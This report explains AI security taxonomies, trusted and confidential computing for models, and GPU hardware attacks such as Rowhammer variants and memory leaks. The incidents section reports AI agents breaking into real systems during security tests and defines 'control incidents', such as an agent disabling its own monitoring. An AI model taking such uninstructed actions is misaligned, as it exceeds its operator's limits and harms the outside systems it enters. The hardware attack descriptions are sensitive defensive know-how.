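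Huwyler presents the taxonomy as validated because every incident fitted a category. This is a weak test, since a taxonomy with a single catch-all category would also pass it. The study does not report whether a second person sorted the incidents the same way, so readers cannot calculate kappa to measure agreement. It is also inconsistent about its results, as the methods section names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, while the results section puts misuse first and reports few cases of bias.

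A database of public incidents also misses attacks that nobody notices. Victims see a deepfake or an invented legal citation, but a company may never learn that a competitor has copied its model, and an untriggered backdoor causes no incident. The low counts are therefore good evidence that poisoning seldom causes visible harm today, but much weaker evidence that attackers seldom try it.

ATLAS connects its entries to evidence more directly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes a field, added that September, that grades the evidence for each technique. The grade "feasible" means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can filter the catalogue by grade, so a security team with limited time can start with techniques that have worked outside the laboratory.

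The case studies also need careful reading because researchers carried out some of the attacks, although CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems. One case study that MITRE added in October 2021, on backdoors in the models inside mobile apps, closely resembles the road-sign example. It shows that the attack can work on real products, but not how often criminals use it. MITRE has far more evidence about ordinary intrusions. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks draws on 178 known groups of attackers, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

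A catalogue can be useful even when its entries are rare in practice. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without constant supervision, to ATLAS techniques and looked for steps that many attacks depend on. A list of goals could not reveal these shared steps, and a defender who blocks one stops every attack that needs it. For example, if three attacks all require the agent to accept a malicious add-on, checking add-ons is a better use of time than preparing for each attack separately.

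*OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) describes an OWASP tool that classifies an organisation's use of agents. The tool has six levels of adoption, from unapproved use by employees to agents that a company builds itself, and four levels of governance. A company whose oversight is too weak for its agents can add controls or reduce what the agents may do. John Sotiropoulos of OWASP said that repeatedly giving busy teams new guidance imposes a "cognitive tax" on them. The same concern applies to a catalogue that changes every month.

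### Incidents without an outside attacker

Most of these schemes assume an adversary. Vassilev and colleagues define both availability breakdowns and integrity violations as "deliberate interference", and they exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attack. ATLAS describes what adversaries do, and Huwyler criticises it for largely leaving out failures that don't involve one. A classifier that misreads snow-covered signs therefore falls outside both schemes, even if it causes more accidents than attacks do.

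AI agents have made this omission more important. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. No outsider had poisoned the models or injected instructions, so none of NIST's categories for attacks on AI systems applies.

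The following month, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA named such events "control incidents." Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and they define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action.

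This definition fits an agent that disables its own monitoring to finish a task sooner. It is harder to apply to a cybersecurity test in which the operator tells an agent to break into a simulated company and the agent breaks into a real one. In one sense, the agent has followed its instructions. The action counts as uninstructed only when described more narrowly, as an attack on a real company, which nobody requested. The definition's reference to implicit limits supports this reading, since few operators would think they had to say that real companies were off limits. Analysts could still disagree, especially if the agent had little evidence that the target was real.

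The company whose systems the agent entered can classify the event more simply, as an intrusion. Using ETSI's ontology, it can attribute the intrusion to an AI threat agent, a special kind of threat agent that can observe, react and learn. ETSI designed this class for AI in "adversarial mode", which usually suggests a human attacker, but the victim's losses and immediate response are much the same with or without one. The developer and the victim can therefore classify the same event differently and both be correct.

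For the developer, the classification depends on the cause, which may not be clear from the agent's behaviour. An agent that sends confidential files to an outside address may have obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page, which would be a prompt injection, or acted without one, which would be a control incident. The fixes also differ, because blocking the web page does not stop an agent that exceeds its limits unprompted. To tell which happened, investigators need a record of everything the agent read. Even that may not be enough if the cause is a backdoor, because the attacker may have planted a document in the training data months earlier.

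## Hardware as a trusted base

A log of what an agent read is useful only if the computer recorded it correctly. Signature checks, accuracy tests and backdoor scans also assume that a chip does the arithmetic its designers specified. The hardware therefore belongs to the system's trusted base, the components that everyone relies on without checking them further.

A component is "trusted" here if other components rely on it, whether or not anyone has shown that it deserves that reliance. A badly designed chip can therefore be part of a trusted base. ETSI's *The role of hardware in security of AI* (2022) blurs the distinction between being trusted and being secure when it argues that roots of trust are secure by design because they are "inherently trusted". Other components' reliance on a chip is a reason to make it secure, but does not make it secure. ETSI defines trustworthiness more carefully,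 as depending on experience or evidence and on assurance that a system will behave predictably even under stress.

A root of trust is the component from which all later checks start, such as a small piece of boot code that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the processor. It begins a chain of trust, in which each component measures the next by hashing its code before handing over control. The boot code measures the firmware, the firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, and so on.

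A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. ETSI's broader term is "hardware-mediated execution enclave". Attestation is a signed report from the hardware that proves to a remote party what code it is running.

### Where the taxonomies stop

ETSI's *Problem Statement* and NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) both put most hardware attacks outside their scope, but neither ignores hardware completely. NIST's taxonomy mentions two hardware techniques, Rowhammer (which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours) and reading electromagnetic traces, but only as ways to extract a model.

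This explains an odd result in the tables of Kiribuchi and colleagues. They matched Rowhammer, which is missing from their ATLAS table, to "model extraction" in NIST's taxonomy. That match leaves out attacks that ruin a model's accuracy by flipping bits, which violate integrity or availability, even though their own description of Rowhammer includes them.

Leaving hardware to other catalogues is reasonable if those catalogues cover it. MITRE maintains a list of common software and hardware weaknesses. In March 2021, its hardware design view contained 95 of the list's 918 weaknesses, in 12 categories such as memory, power and debugging. ETSI described the list as still strongly biased towards software. A chip designer can use such a list to identify a weak memory design, but an analyst has to work out whether that weakness would let an attacker make a model misread stop signs as speed limits,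 because neither the hardware list nor the catalogues of machine learning threats make that connection.

### The argument for relying on hardware

The case for putting hardware in the trusted base has four premises:

1. Checking must start somewhere.
2. Hardware is harder to alter than software.
3. Hardware can measure a computer's state and sign the result.
4. Attackers with physical access are outside the threat model.

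A system needs a starting point for trust because each check depends on another. If a program checks the signature on the road-sign supplier's monthly update, an attacker could alter that program, so something else must check it, and so on until the chain reaches something that nothing checks. A NIST white paper that ETSI cites makes the same point. This argument shows that every system has a trusted base, but not that the base should be hardware. It also gives a reason to keep the base small. If each module had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, a base of five modules would have a 95% chance of containing no such flaws, and a base of 50 modules only a 61% chance.

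The case for starting with hardware rests on the claim that it resists alteration. Malware that controls the operating system can rewrite any program on the disk, but it cannot rewrite code fixed in silicon, so the first check remains intact. This protects only against changes made after manufacture. The chip may already have been flawed when it left the factory, and mistakes in fixed code are hard to repair. ETSI warns that fixes for hardware flaws are often only partial, that vulnerable equipment can be hard to reach, and that no single party can inspect most layers of a modern hardware system. The claim is also weaker for firmware, because manufacturers can usually update it.

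Signed measurements let the supplier distinguish approved software from altered software on a server in another country. However, a measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. A program with a dangerous bug still has a valid hash, and ETSI notes that running software in a trusted execution environment does not repair its vulnerabilities. A measurement taken at launch also stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug. The signature is reliable only if the signing key stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key from a chip could sign a false report.

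The most doubtful premise is that physical attackers can be ruled out. If they can be, the defender has to stop only malware, other customers and administrators who work through software. GlobalPlatform, the industry body whose definition ETSI adopts, describes a trusted execution environment as protecting against general software attacks and resisting "a set of defined threats", which need not include someone who opens the case. In a data centre, locks and guards make it plausible to rule out outsiders, but the cloud provider owns the building and is often the party the customer wants protection from. In the road-sign system, the premise is false for the deployed chip, because a car's owner can keep the chip on a workbench for months.

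In 2022, ETSI suggested the better approach of estimating how much effort an attack takes. Anyone who has a chip can try to read secrets from its power use, but doing so may be too expensive. The supplier can then assess whether extracting the weights from a car would cost a competitor more than training a rival classifier.

Trusted hardware lets a remote customer learn what software started on a machine and keep data from the machine's operator if the chip's design is correct, the factory built it as designed, the signing key stays secret and nobody physically tampers with the machine. Published attacks have targeted each of these conditions.

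### A protected deployment, step by step

Suppose the supplier rents a cloud server to run a large version of its classifier, which labels the difficult pictures that cars send back. It does not want the cloud provider to see the weights or the pictures. The server has an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which can run a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer) in isolated, encrypted memory, and an NVIDIA GPU with a similar confidential mode. The annexes of ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) give the general steps for building such an environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the steps for Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

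To prepare, the supplier encrypts the weights with a key it keeps, uploads the encrypted file, and records the measurements it expects from its approved software.

**Measured boot.** Each component hashes the next one before starting it and adds the result to a running record:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

Here cᵢ is the code of the next component, H is a hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and mᵢ is the record so far. If an attacker changes one byte of the second component, m₂ and every later value change. Malware that starts afterwards can add to the record but cannot restore the expected value, because that would require finding an input with a chosen hash. Measured boot only records what starts, while secure boot blocks any component that lacks a valid signature. On the rented server, the processor also measures the supplier's virtual machine as it launches.

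The GPU starts in its confidential mode and attests to its state with a signed report. In ETSI's sequence, the environment on the processor requests a matching environment on the accelerator, then receives and verifies its measurements. The two sides can then establish a shared key to encrypt data passing between them.

**Attestation to the supplier.** The supplier sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a report containing this number and the measurements, and the supplier receives this report with the GPU's report. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report made before someone altered the software. The supplier checks that both signatures trace back to the manufacturers' public keys and that the measurements match its list.

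If everything matches, the supplier sends the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only the environment that produced the report can read it. Without this encryption, the operator could attest one machine and deliver the key to another.

During inference, the environment decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU's protected memory. The incoming pictures and outgoing labels are encrypted. The operator can still see that the machine is busy, how much data moves and when.

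Each step replaces a broad assumption with a narrower one, which the supplier must still accept.

| Step | What the supplier gains | What it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Measured boot | A record of the software that started | The first boot code, which nothing measures |
| Attestation of the processor | Evidence that a genuine chip made the record | The chip's design and Intel's handling of its keys |
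| Attestation of the GPU | The same evidence for the accelerator | The GPU's design and firmware, and NVIDIA's handling of its keys |
| Release of the key | Only approved software can decrypt the weights | The supplier's own judgement of what to approve |
| Inference in isolation | Administrators cannot read the weights or pictures | Isolation that holds for as long as the program runs |

The supplier now has to trust two chip manufacturers instead of the cloud provider's administrators. This is usually a good exchange, because a manufacturer has no access to the running machine and would lose customers everywhere if it cheated. But it concentrates the risk, since one design flaw could affect every server that uses the chip.

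### Checking a GPU without trusting it

Early trusted execution environments covered only the main processor, and neural networks ran slowly inside them. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) reserved 128 megabytes of protected memory, while VGG16, a standard image classifier, needed about 550 megabytes. Tramèr and Boneh (*Slalom*, 2018) found that an unprotected GPU ran such networks at least 50 times as fast as an SGX enclave. They therefore designed a system in which the enclave sends most of the computation to the GPU and checks the results.

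This works because most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose the enclave gives the GPU two n × n matrices, A and B, and gets back a matrix C that should equal AB. Instead of multiplying A by B, the enclave picks a random vector s and tests whether

Cs = A(Bs)

Freivalds's test, published in 1977, checks a claimed product of two n by n matrices. It needs three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, or 3n² ordinary multiplications, while computing the product the standard way needs n³. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, that is 3 million multiplications instead of 1 billion.

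A correct C always passes the test, but an incorrect one can pass by chance. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the GPU returns a C with 51 instead of 50. If s = (1, 1), then Bs = (11, 15) and A(Bs) = (41, 93), while Cs = (41, 94), so the test detects the error. If s = (1, 0), both A(Bs) and Cs equal (19, 43), so the test misses it. The test misses this error whenever the second entry of s is 0, which happens half the time if the enclave chooses each entry as 0 or 1 at random.

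One half is also the highest probability of missing any error in a matrix of any size. If the entries of s come from a set of size |S|, a single test misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/|S|, and k independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ. With binary entries, 20 tests reduce this probability to about one in a million and require 60 million multiplications for the matrices above. A single test achieves the same probability if the entries are drawn from about a million values.

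The test requires exact equality, so Slalom first rounds the network's numbers to integers, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Because the weights stay fixed during inference, the enclave can calculate part of the test in advance. For a layer that multiplies its input x by weights W, it stores s and Ws, and then needs only one multiplication for each number in the layer's input and output. The enclave must keep s secret, because a dishonest server that knew s could design errors that pass. The steps between the multiplications are hard to check this way, but they made up only about 1.5% of VGG16's computation, so the enclave does them itself.

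Slalom can also hide the user's input from the GPU. Before a request arrives, the enclave picks a random r and calculates f(r), where f is the layer's multiplication. When the request arrives, the enclave sends the GPU x + r instead of the layer's input x, receives f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), and subtracts f(r). If f multiplies by 3, x is 5 and r is 9, the GPU receives 14 and returns 42, and the enclave subtracts 27 to get 15. Slalom performs this arithmetic modulo a prime number and uses each r only once, so x + r looks random to the GPU.

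With checking alone, Slalom ran 6 to 20 times as fast as the whole network inside the enclave, and 4 to 11 times as fast when it also hid the inputs. Even at its best, it was at least 2.5 times slower than an unprotected GPU. Tramèr and Boneh also compared cryptographic methods that need no trusted hardware at the server. A proof of correct inference was at least 200 times slower than the enclave, and a method for hiding inputs was at least 1,000 times slower.

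Slalom suits a customer who doubts that a provider ran the advertised model, or who wants to keep pictures private. It does not hide the weights from the server, so the road-sign supplier, whose main worry is theft of its weights, would gain little. Slalom removes the GPU from the trusted base, so a faulty or malicious accelerator could delay an answer but would have only a tiny chance of falsifying one. A confidential GPU is faster and hides the weights, but the customer must trust its design.

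### From no protected accelerators to confidential GPUs

In March 2022, ETSI called specialised accelerators a "grey area" and knew of no trusted execution environment for them. It presented Slalom and Myelin as recent advances. Myelin, a 2018 system from Berkeley, compiled a model's essential routines into a single library that ran entirely inside the enclave. ETSI predicted that chip designers could add isolation to new accelerators fairly easily, because they did not have to maintain compatibility with old designs, and that accelerators might one day normally run in isolation.

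The first part of that prediction has come true for NVIDIA's GPUs. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, introduced a confidential mode, and the later Blackwell generation also protects the links between GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with H100s on its A3 servers, using Intel TDX for the processor. The paper tests two language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on a single confidential H100 to find how much spare capacity an operator should reserve. Isolation is still an option rather than the default.

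On servers where the GPU is itself protected, operators no longer have to choose between a protected processor and a fast GPU. ETSI's *Problem Statement* still described that choice in January 2025, warning that a trusted execution environment might not match the performance of ordinary processors or GPUs. SGX did have this limitation.

### What protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the overhead of the confidential modes on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload on it twice with identical disks, once with the modes on and once with them off.

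| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

In confidential mode, the GPU's arithmetic was almost as fast as before. Most of the delay came from the encrypted channel that carries commands from the processor to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. A common inference program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, adding 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51. In a simplified test program, bundling all the commands of a step into one reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

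The 39% loss came instead from the way standard software copies each new token back to the processor. Normally the GPU works on the next step during the copy. In confidential mode it had to wait, and with 64 simultaneous requests the output of one small model fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. Changing the software to do the copying in a separate worker removed nearly all of this loss. An operator who switches on confidential mode without adapting the software might therefore conclude that protection reduces throughput far more than it has to.

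Encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows that traffic by about 10%, and no software change removes this slowdown. Encryption slows training more than inference because training exchanges far more data between GPUs. A training run that normally takes ten days would take about a day longer.

The small percentages are less precise than they look. At the setting used for the eight-GPU figure, single runs showed speed losses of about 1% and 4.8%, while the medians of two sets of five runs were 2.8% and 3.6%. The loss was larger for short answers, at about 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens. Still, NVIDIA also reports a loss in the low single digits, and the measurements give no reason to expect a well-configured server to lose a third of its speed.

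Some drawbacks do not appear in these figures. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the time that attestation and start-up take. Moving data from the processor to the GPU was about 15 times slower, which matters little once the weights are loaded but would delay a server that often switches between models. NVIDIA also disables detailed performance tracing and restricts precise timers in confidential mode, because both could leak information, so engineers have fewer tools to find out why a program is slow. Asad and Grunseid assumed that the security guarantee holds and measured only its effect on performance.

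### What ETSI requires of the platform

ETSI's May 2026 specification covers computing platforms for AI in data centres and in edge computing, where smaller machines run models close to users. ETSI documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and many of the protections in the deployment above are only recommendations.

| Subject | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Use secure boot | – |
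| Physical interfaces | Disable external ones, such as debugging ports, after manufacture | – |
| Stored and transmitted models | Keep them confidential | Allow decryption only on a designated accelerator |
| Model integrity | – | Verify the model before inference |
| Running models | Process them in secure, isolated environments | Protect the link between processor and accelerator |
| Shared accelerators | Keep each customer to its own resources and quota | Isolate customers by hardware instead of software |
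| Logs | Prevent unauthorised access | Prevent changes after recording |

A provider could probably meet every "shall" requirement in the specification with isolation enforced by its own software. The road-sign supplier would then still have to trust the provider's administrators, which confidential computing is meant to make unnecessary. A customer who wants the full sequence of attestation and key release should ask for it explicitly, because a claim of compliance does not show that the provider offers it.

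Auditors could reasonably disagree even about which requirements are mandatory. In the clause on running models, ETSI writes that the service "shall satisfy the following requirements", but several of the requirements listed begin with "should". In the clause on stored models, the rule that no customer shall gain access to another's content appears in a list that the service only "should" satisfy.

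The hardware components appear in an annex, which describes separate roots of trust, unique keys and isolated environments for the host processor and for each accelerator. The annex is informative, so compliance does not depend on it. ETSI's drafters replaced "shall" with "should" throughout it in March 2026, two months before publication, and gave no reason in the document's change history. The weaker wording avoids tying the specification to the few manufacturers whose accelerators already have these components.

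The specification also fits the car less well than the server. ETSI did not write it for makers of phones and embedded devices, but allows them to adapt it to their own constraints. Its most useful recommendation for the car is to bind the decryption of models on edge devices to a designated accelerator. The supplier could encrypt each update so that only the chips in its customers' cars can decrypt it. A competitor could then not use a copied update file, but could still buy a car and attack the chip.

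### Which attacks trusted hardware helps against

Trusted hardware protects the computation from the people who control the machine, provided the hardware works as intended. Most attacks on machine learning come through the data, the queries or the finished model instead, as the table shows.

| Attack | Does it help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator or an intruder copies the weights from memory | Yes | Software outside the environment cannot read them |
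| Someone alters the weights or code on the server | Yes, if the environment verifies them when it loads them | Altered files give different measurements |
| Reinstalling an old version of the model | Partly | Attestation identifies the version, but the owner must reject old ones |
| An infected compiler | Partly | Attestation can show which compiler ran, but not that it was clean |
| Data poisoning | No | The hardware trains correctly on false data |
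| A backdoor in the weights or architecture | No | The hardware runs the backdoor correctly |
| Evasion | Slightly | Secret weights force the attacker to use queries or substitute models |
| Prompt injection | No | The malicious text arrives as ordinary input |
| Energy-latency attacks | No | The expensive computation is genuine |
| Model extraction through queries | No | The attacker uses the answers, which must leave the environment |
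| Membership inference and extraction of memorised text | No | The information is in the answers |
| The operator switches the machine off | No | The operator controls the power and the network |

Trusted execution environments provide confidentiality and integrity but not availability. ETSI's specification covers availability by other means, such as a service that resumes training after a failure. The integrity they provide means only that code and data stay as their owner supplied them, which is ETSI's "accuracy and completeness" of information. They cannot make the model's answers correct.

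Suppose the stop signs that the clerk labelled as speed limits enter the training data, and the supplier then trains the classifier on a confidential server. The processor and GPU attest correctly and nobody reads or alters the data during training, but the classifier still learns the clerk's errors. The supplier encrypts the weights and releases the key only to approved hardware, which then runs the poisoned model as supplied. The protection might even do harm if the carmaker took the attestation report as evidence that the classifier was safe.

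Attestation is more useful against the contractor who hides pictures in the weights. If the supplier has reviewed the training code, the measurement proves that the contractor ran that code. The supplier still has to find the hidden function during its review, because malicious code also produces a valid measurement.

Isolation can also interfere with other defences. ETSI recommends that the platform offer a service that analyses queries and results to detect attacks on a model, including adversarial inputs and attempts to steal the model through queries. A cloud provider cannot do this from outside a confidential environment, because it sees only encrypted traffic. The detector would have to run inside the environment, and the customer would have to approve its code and add it to the trusted base.

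## Attacks on the hardware itself

Programmers rely on memory to return exactly what a program stored there, and on chips to keep programs from accessing each other's data. Researchers have broken both expectations on GPUs, sometimes with only permission to run an ordinary program. Other attacks require a probe near the chip, a device between the processor and its memory, or an accomplice where the chip is designed or made.

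### How Rowhammer changes a weight

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in rows of tiny cells. Reading anything in a row activates the whole row, and each activation drains a little charge from the rows beside it. The chip refreshes every row's charge at regular intervals, but in an attack called Rowhammer, a program activates one row so often between refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Ordinary access permissions do not prevent this because the attacker never writes to the victim's data.

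The damage depends on which bit flips. Models often store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign s, five for the exponent e and ten for the fraction m. For ordinary values, the weight equals

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The same flip multiplies nearly any weight between −1 and 1 by 65,536. Flipping the lowest fraction bit would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005. A network adds up many weighted inputs, so one weight that is tens of thousands of times too large can dominate the sum.

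### GPUHammer

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a discrete graphics card. The target was an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a 48 GB GDDR6 workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. The attacker needs no equipment, only permission to run a program on a GPU that is time-shared with another customer. The attack also requires the card's error correction to be off.

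The A6000's memory has a built-in defence that appears to track up to 16 frequently activated rows in each bank, a section of the memory chip, and to refresh their neighbours early. The attack overwhelmed this defence by activating at least 17 rows. With 24 rows, each received about 16,000 activations per refresh period, not far above the threshold of about 12,300 at which the most sensitive bits flipped. A defence that tracked 32 rows would have forced the attacker to use at least 33, and the same total number of activations would then have given each row fewer than 12,000, which is below that threshold.

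The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested, and tried four of these flips on five image classifiers. Two of the flips changed the top exponent bit of a weight. In ResNet50, for example, one reduced accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08% and the other reduced it to 0.02%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. The other two flips changed fraction bits and affected accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

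These figures are the worst of 50 attempts on each model, which took about 30 minutes. The attack also relied on a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, which let the attacker place the victim's weights on a weak cell. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged because none of the eight bits lined up with the top exponent bit. Neither an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, nor a laptop RTX 3080 showed any flips.

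A classifier that gets almost every input wrong has lost its integrity and, under ETSI's and NIST's approaches, its availability as well. A signature check before loading would not help, because the file on the disk is still correct.

### Error correction and its cost

NVIDIA confirmed the problem. In its July 2025 security notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), NVIDIA cited the researchers' finding that error correction (ECC) stopped the attack. With ECC on, the GPU stores extra check bits alongside the data and uses them to repair errors.

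In a standard code of this kind, any two valid patterns of data and check bits differ in at least four places. One flip leaves the stored pattern closest to the original, so the GPU can restore it. Two flips can leave it equally close to several valid patterns, so the GPU detects an error but cannot repair it. Three flips can leave it one bit away from a wrong pattern, in which case the GPU "corrects" the data to that pattern and continues running.

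On the A6000, ECC takes up about 6.5% (3 gigabytes) of the memory. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. The same group later found two cloud providers renting out workstation GPUs with ECC off by default, so some operators evidently prefer the speed.

### From one wrong bit to the whole computer

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) used Rowhammer to take over an A6000 GPU and then the computer that contained it. Each program on a GPU uses its own virtual addresses, which a page table translates into real locations in memory. The GPU keeps page tables in the same memory as the programs' data, so Rowhammer can change them too.

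Suppose an entry in the attacker's page table points to page 5, or 0101 in binary. If the first bit flips, the entry points to page 13, or 1101. If page 13 holds another part of the attacker's page table, the attacker's program can rewrite that table and give itself access to any location in the GPU's memory. Much of the work was getting page tables into the right places, because NVIDIA does not document where its driver puts them.

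With ECC off, the researchers read another program's secret keys and a language model's weights. They also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which reduced the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to 0%. This attack doesn't alter the weights, so comparing them with a trusted copy would not detect it.

The researchers then used the GPU to corrupt data belonging to its driver, which runs on the main processor, and gained root access (full administrative control of the computer). Turning on the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, did not prevent the attack, because the driver trusted some data in an area where the GPU was allowed to write. Since the attack needs no second customer, it also threatens a workstation whose owner runs an untrusted program.

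GPUBreach violates confidentiality and integrity. It also undermines measured boot, because the record of what software started at boot stays correct after an attacker takes control. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice, and Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty.

### GPUThor defeats error correction

Two other attacks from 2026, GeForge and GDDRHammer, also gained control of the host computer, but only with the IOMMU off. Defeating ECC requires at least two bit flips in the same small block of data, and the first GPU attacks produced too few flips to do this. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then produced far more.

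| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

Earlier attacks activated the row beside the target about as often as the decoy rows used to divert the memory's defence. GPUThor concentrates on the row beside the target, activating it up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. GPUThor also found that the defence acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, not in every interval as earlier work had assumed. With ECC off, GPUThor took over the A6000's host computer in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method.

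With ECC on, the researchers attacked four banks of an A6000 for about a day each and caused 94 errors that the GPU could detect but not correct, or about one an hour. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If errors come 1.02 hours apart and a cloud server takes 0.3 hours to recover, the server is unavailable for

0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

of the time. After the ninth such error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective. A dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

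The researchers also gained root access with ECC on, in two ways. The first exploited a delay of about 10 milliseconds between the GPU detecting a double error and the running program ending. The takeover needed less than one millisecond, but it worked only with the IOMMU off. The second used the only triple flip they found. The GPU changed a fourth bit and recorded a successful correction, as the theory predicts, and this attack worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits took about four days, after which the attack gained control of the GPU's memory in less than two minutes.

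The GPUThor researchers showed root access with ECC on for only one card, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports it for all four. They could not test the other three with ECC on because they rented them from a provider that did not let them enable it. GPUThor's patterns caused no flips on several other cards, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and A30. The A100 uses a similar type of error correction, so a triple flip there could also go unnoticed, but an attacker would first have to produce one. The road-sign supplier's confidential server, whose GPU serves only one customer at a time, is therefore much less exposed than a shared workstation card.

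In guidance published on 21 August 2026, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, and data-centre products where security matters most, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers. ECC alone is no longer a complete defence, and a driver update cannot fully fix the problem. NVIDIA also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. Such monitoring should reveal a clumsy attack, but the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and attackers can also read it to learn when they have flipped a bit. ETSI's May 2026 specification for AI platforms lists a module for detecting hardware abnormalities, but only in a non-binding annex.

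A lasting fix probably requires new memory chips. One option is to count the activations of every row, so that an attacker could not overwhelm a tracker that lists only some of them. Another is a stronger error-correcting code that can repair several bit flips, though it would use more memory and reduce speed further.

Evidence from small devices is weaker. *OpenGL GPU-Based Rowhammer Attack (Work in Progress)* (2025) reports an average of 1,024 bit flips across five runs of more than 20 hours each on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The flips appeared in continuous blocks of 32 rows. Rowhammer usually affects scattered weak cells, so this pattern could instead come from how the device addresses its memory. The experiment needs to be repeated before carmakers draw conclusions from it.

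### Data left behind on a GPU

An attacker can sometimes read data that a previous program left in memory, without having to disturb the memory. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits showed that some GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast working area, between programs. An attacker needed only permission to run a program on the same GPU.

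Through LeftoverLocals, an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a task, or about 181 megabytes for one question to a language model with 7 billion parameters. That was enough for a listening program to reconstruct the answer. The leak violated the user's confidentiality, whereas most theft from chips targets the model's owner.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it in NVIDIA's. Apple fixed its newest processors, Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some products, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears the memory. Clearing memory between programs is far easier than redesigning memory cells, but each maker had to do it separately, and owners of older devices had to wait for an update or go without one.

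### Electromagnetic and power traces

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the calculations it performs. Suppose that a chip uses more power when a result contains more 1s in binary, and that an attacker wants to know whether a secret weight is 3 or 5. The attacker feeds in 1, 2 and 3, and the chip multiplies each by the weight. The first two products contain two 1s for either weight, but the third is 9 (1001 in binary) if the weight is 3 and 15 (1111) if it is 5, so higher power use on the third input indicates that the weight is 5.

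| Input | Result if the weight is 3 | Result if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (two 1s) | 101 (two 1s) |
| 2 | 110 (two 1s) | 1010 (two 1s) |
| 3 | 1001 (two 1s) | 1111 (four 1s) |

A jump in power at the third input reveals that the weight is 5. Real measurements are noisy, so attackers repeat them many times and look for the guess that best fits all the results.

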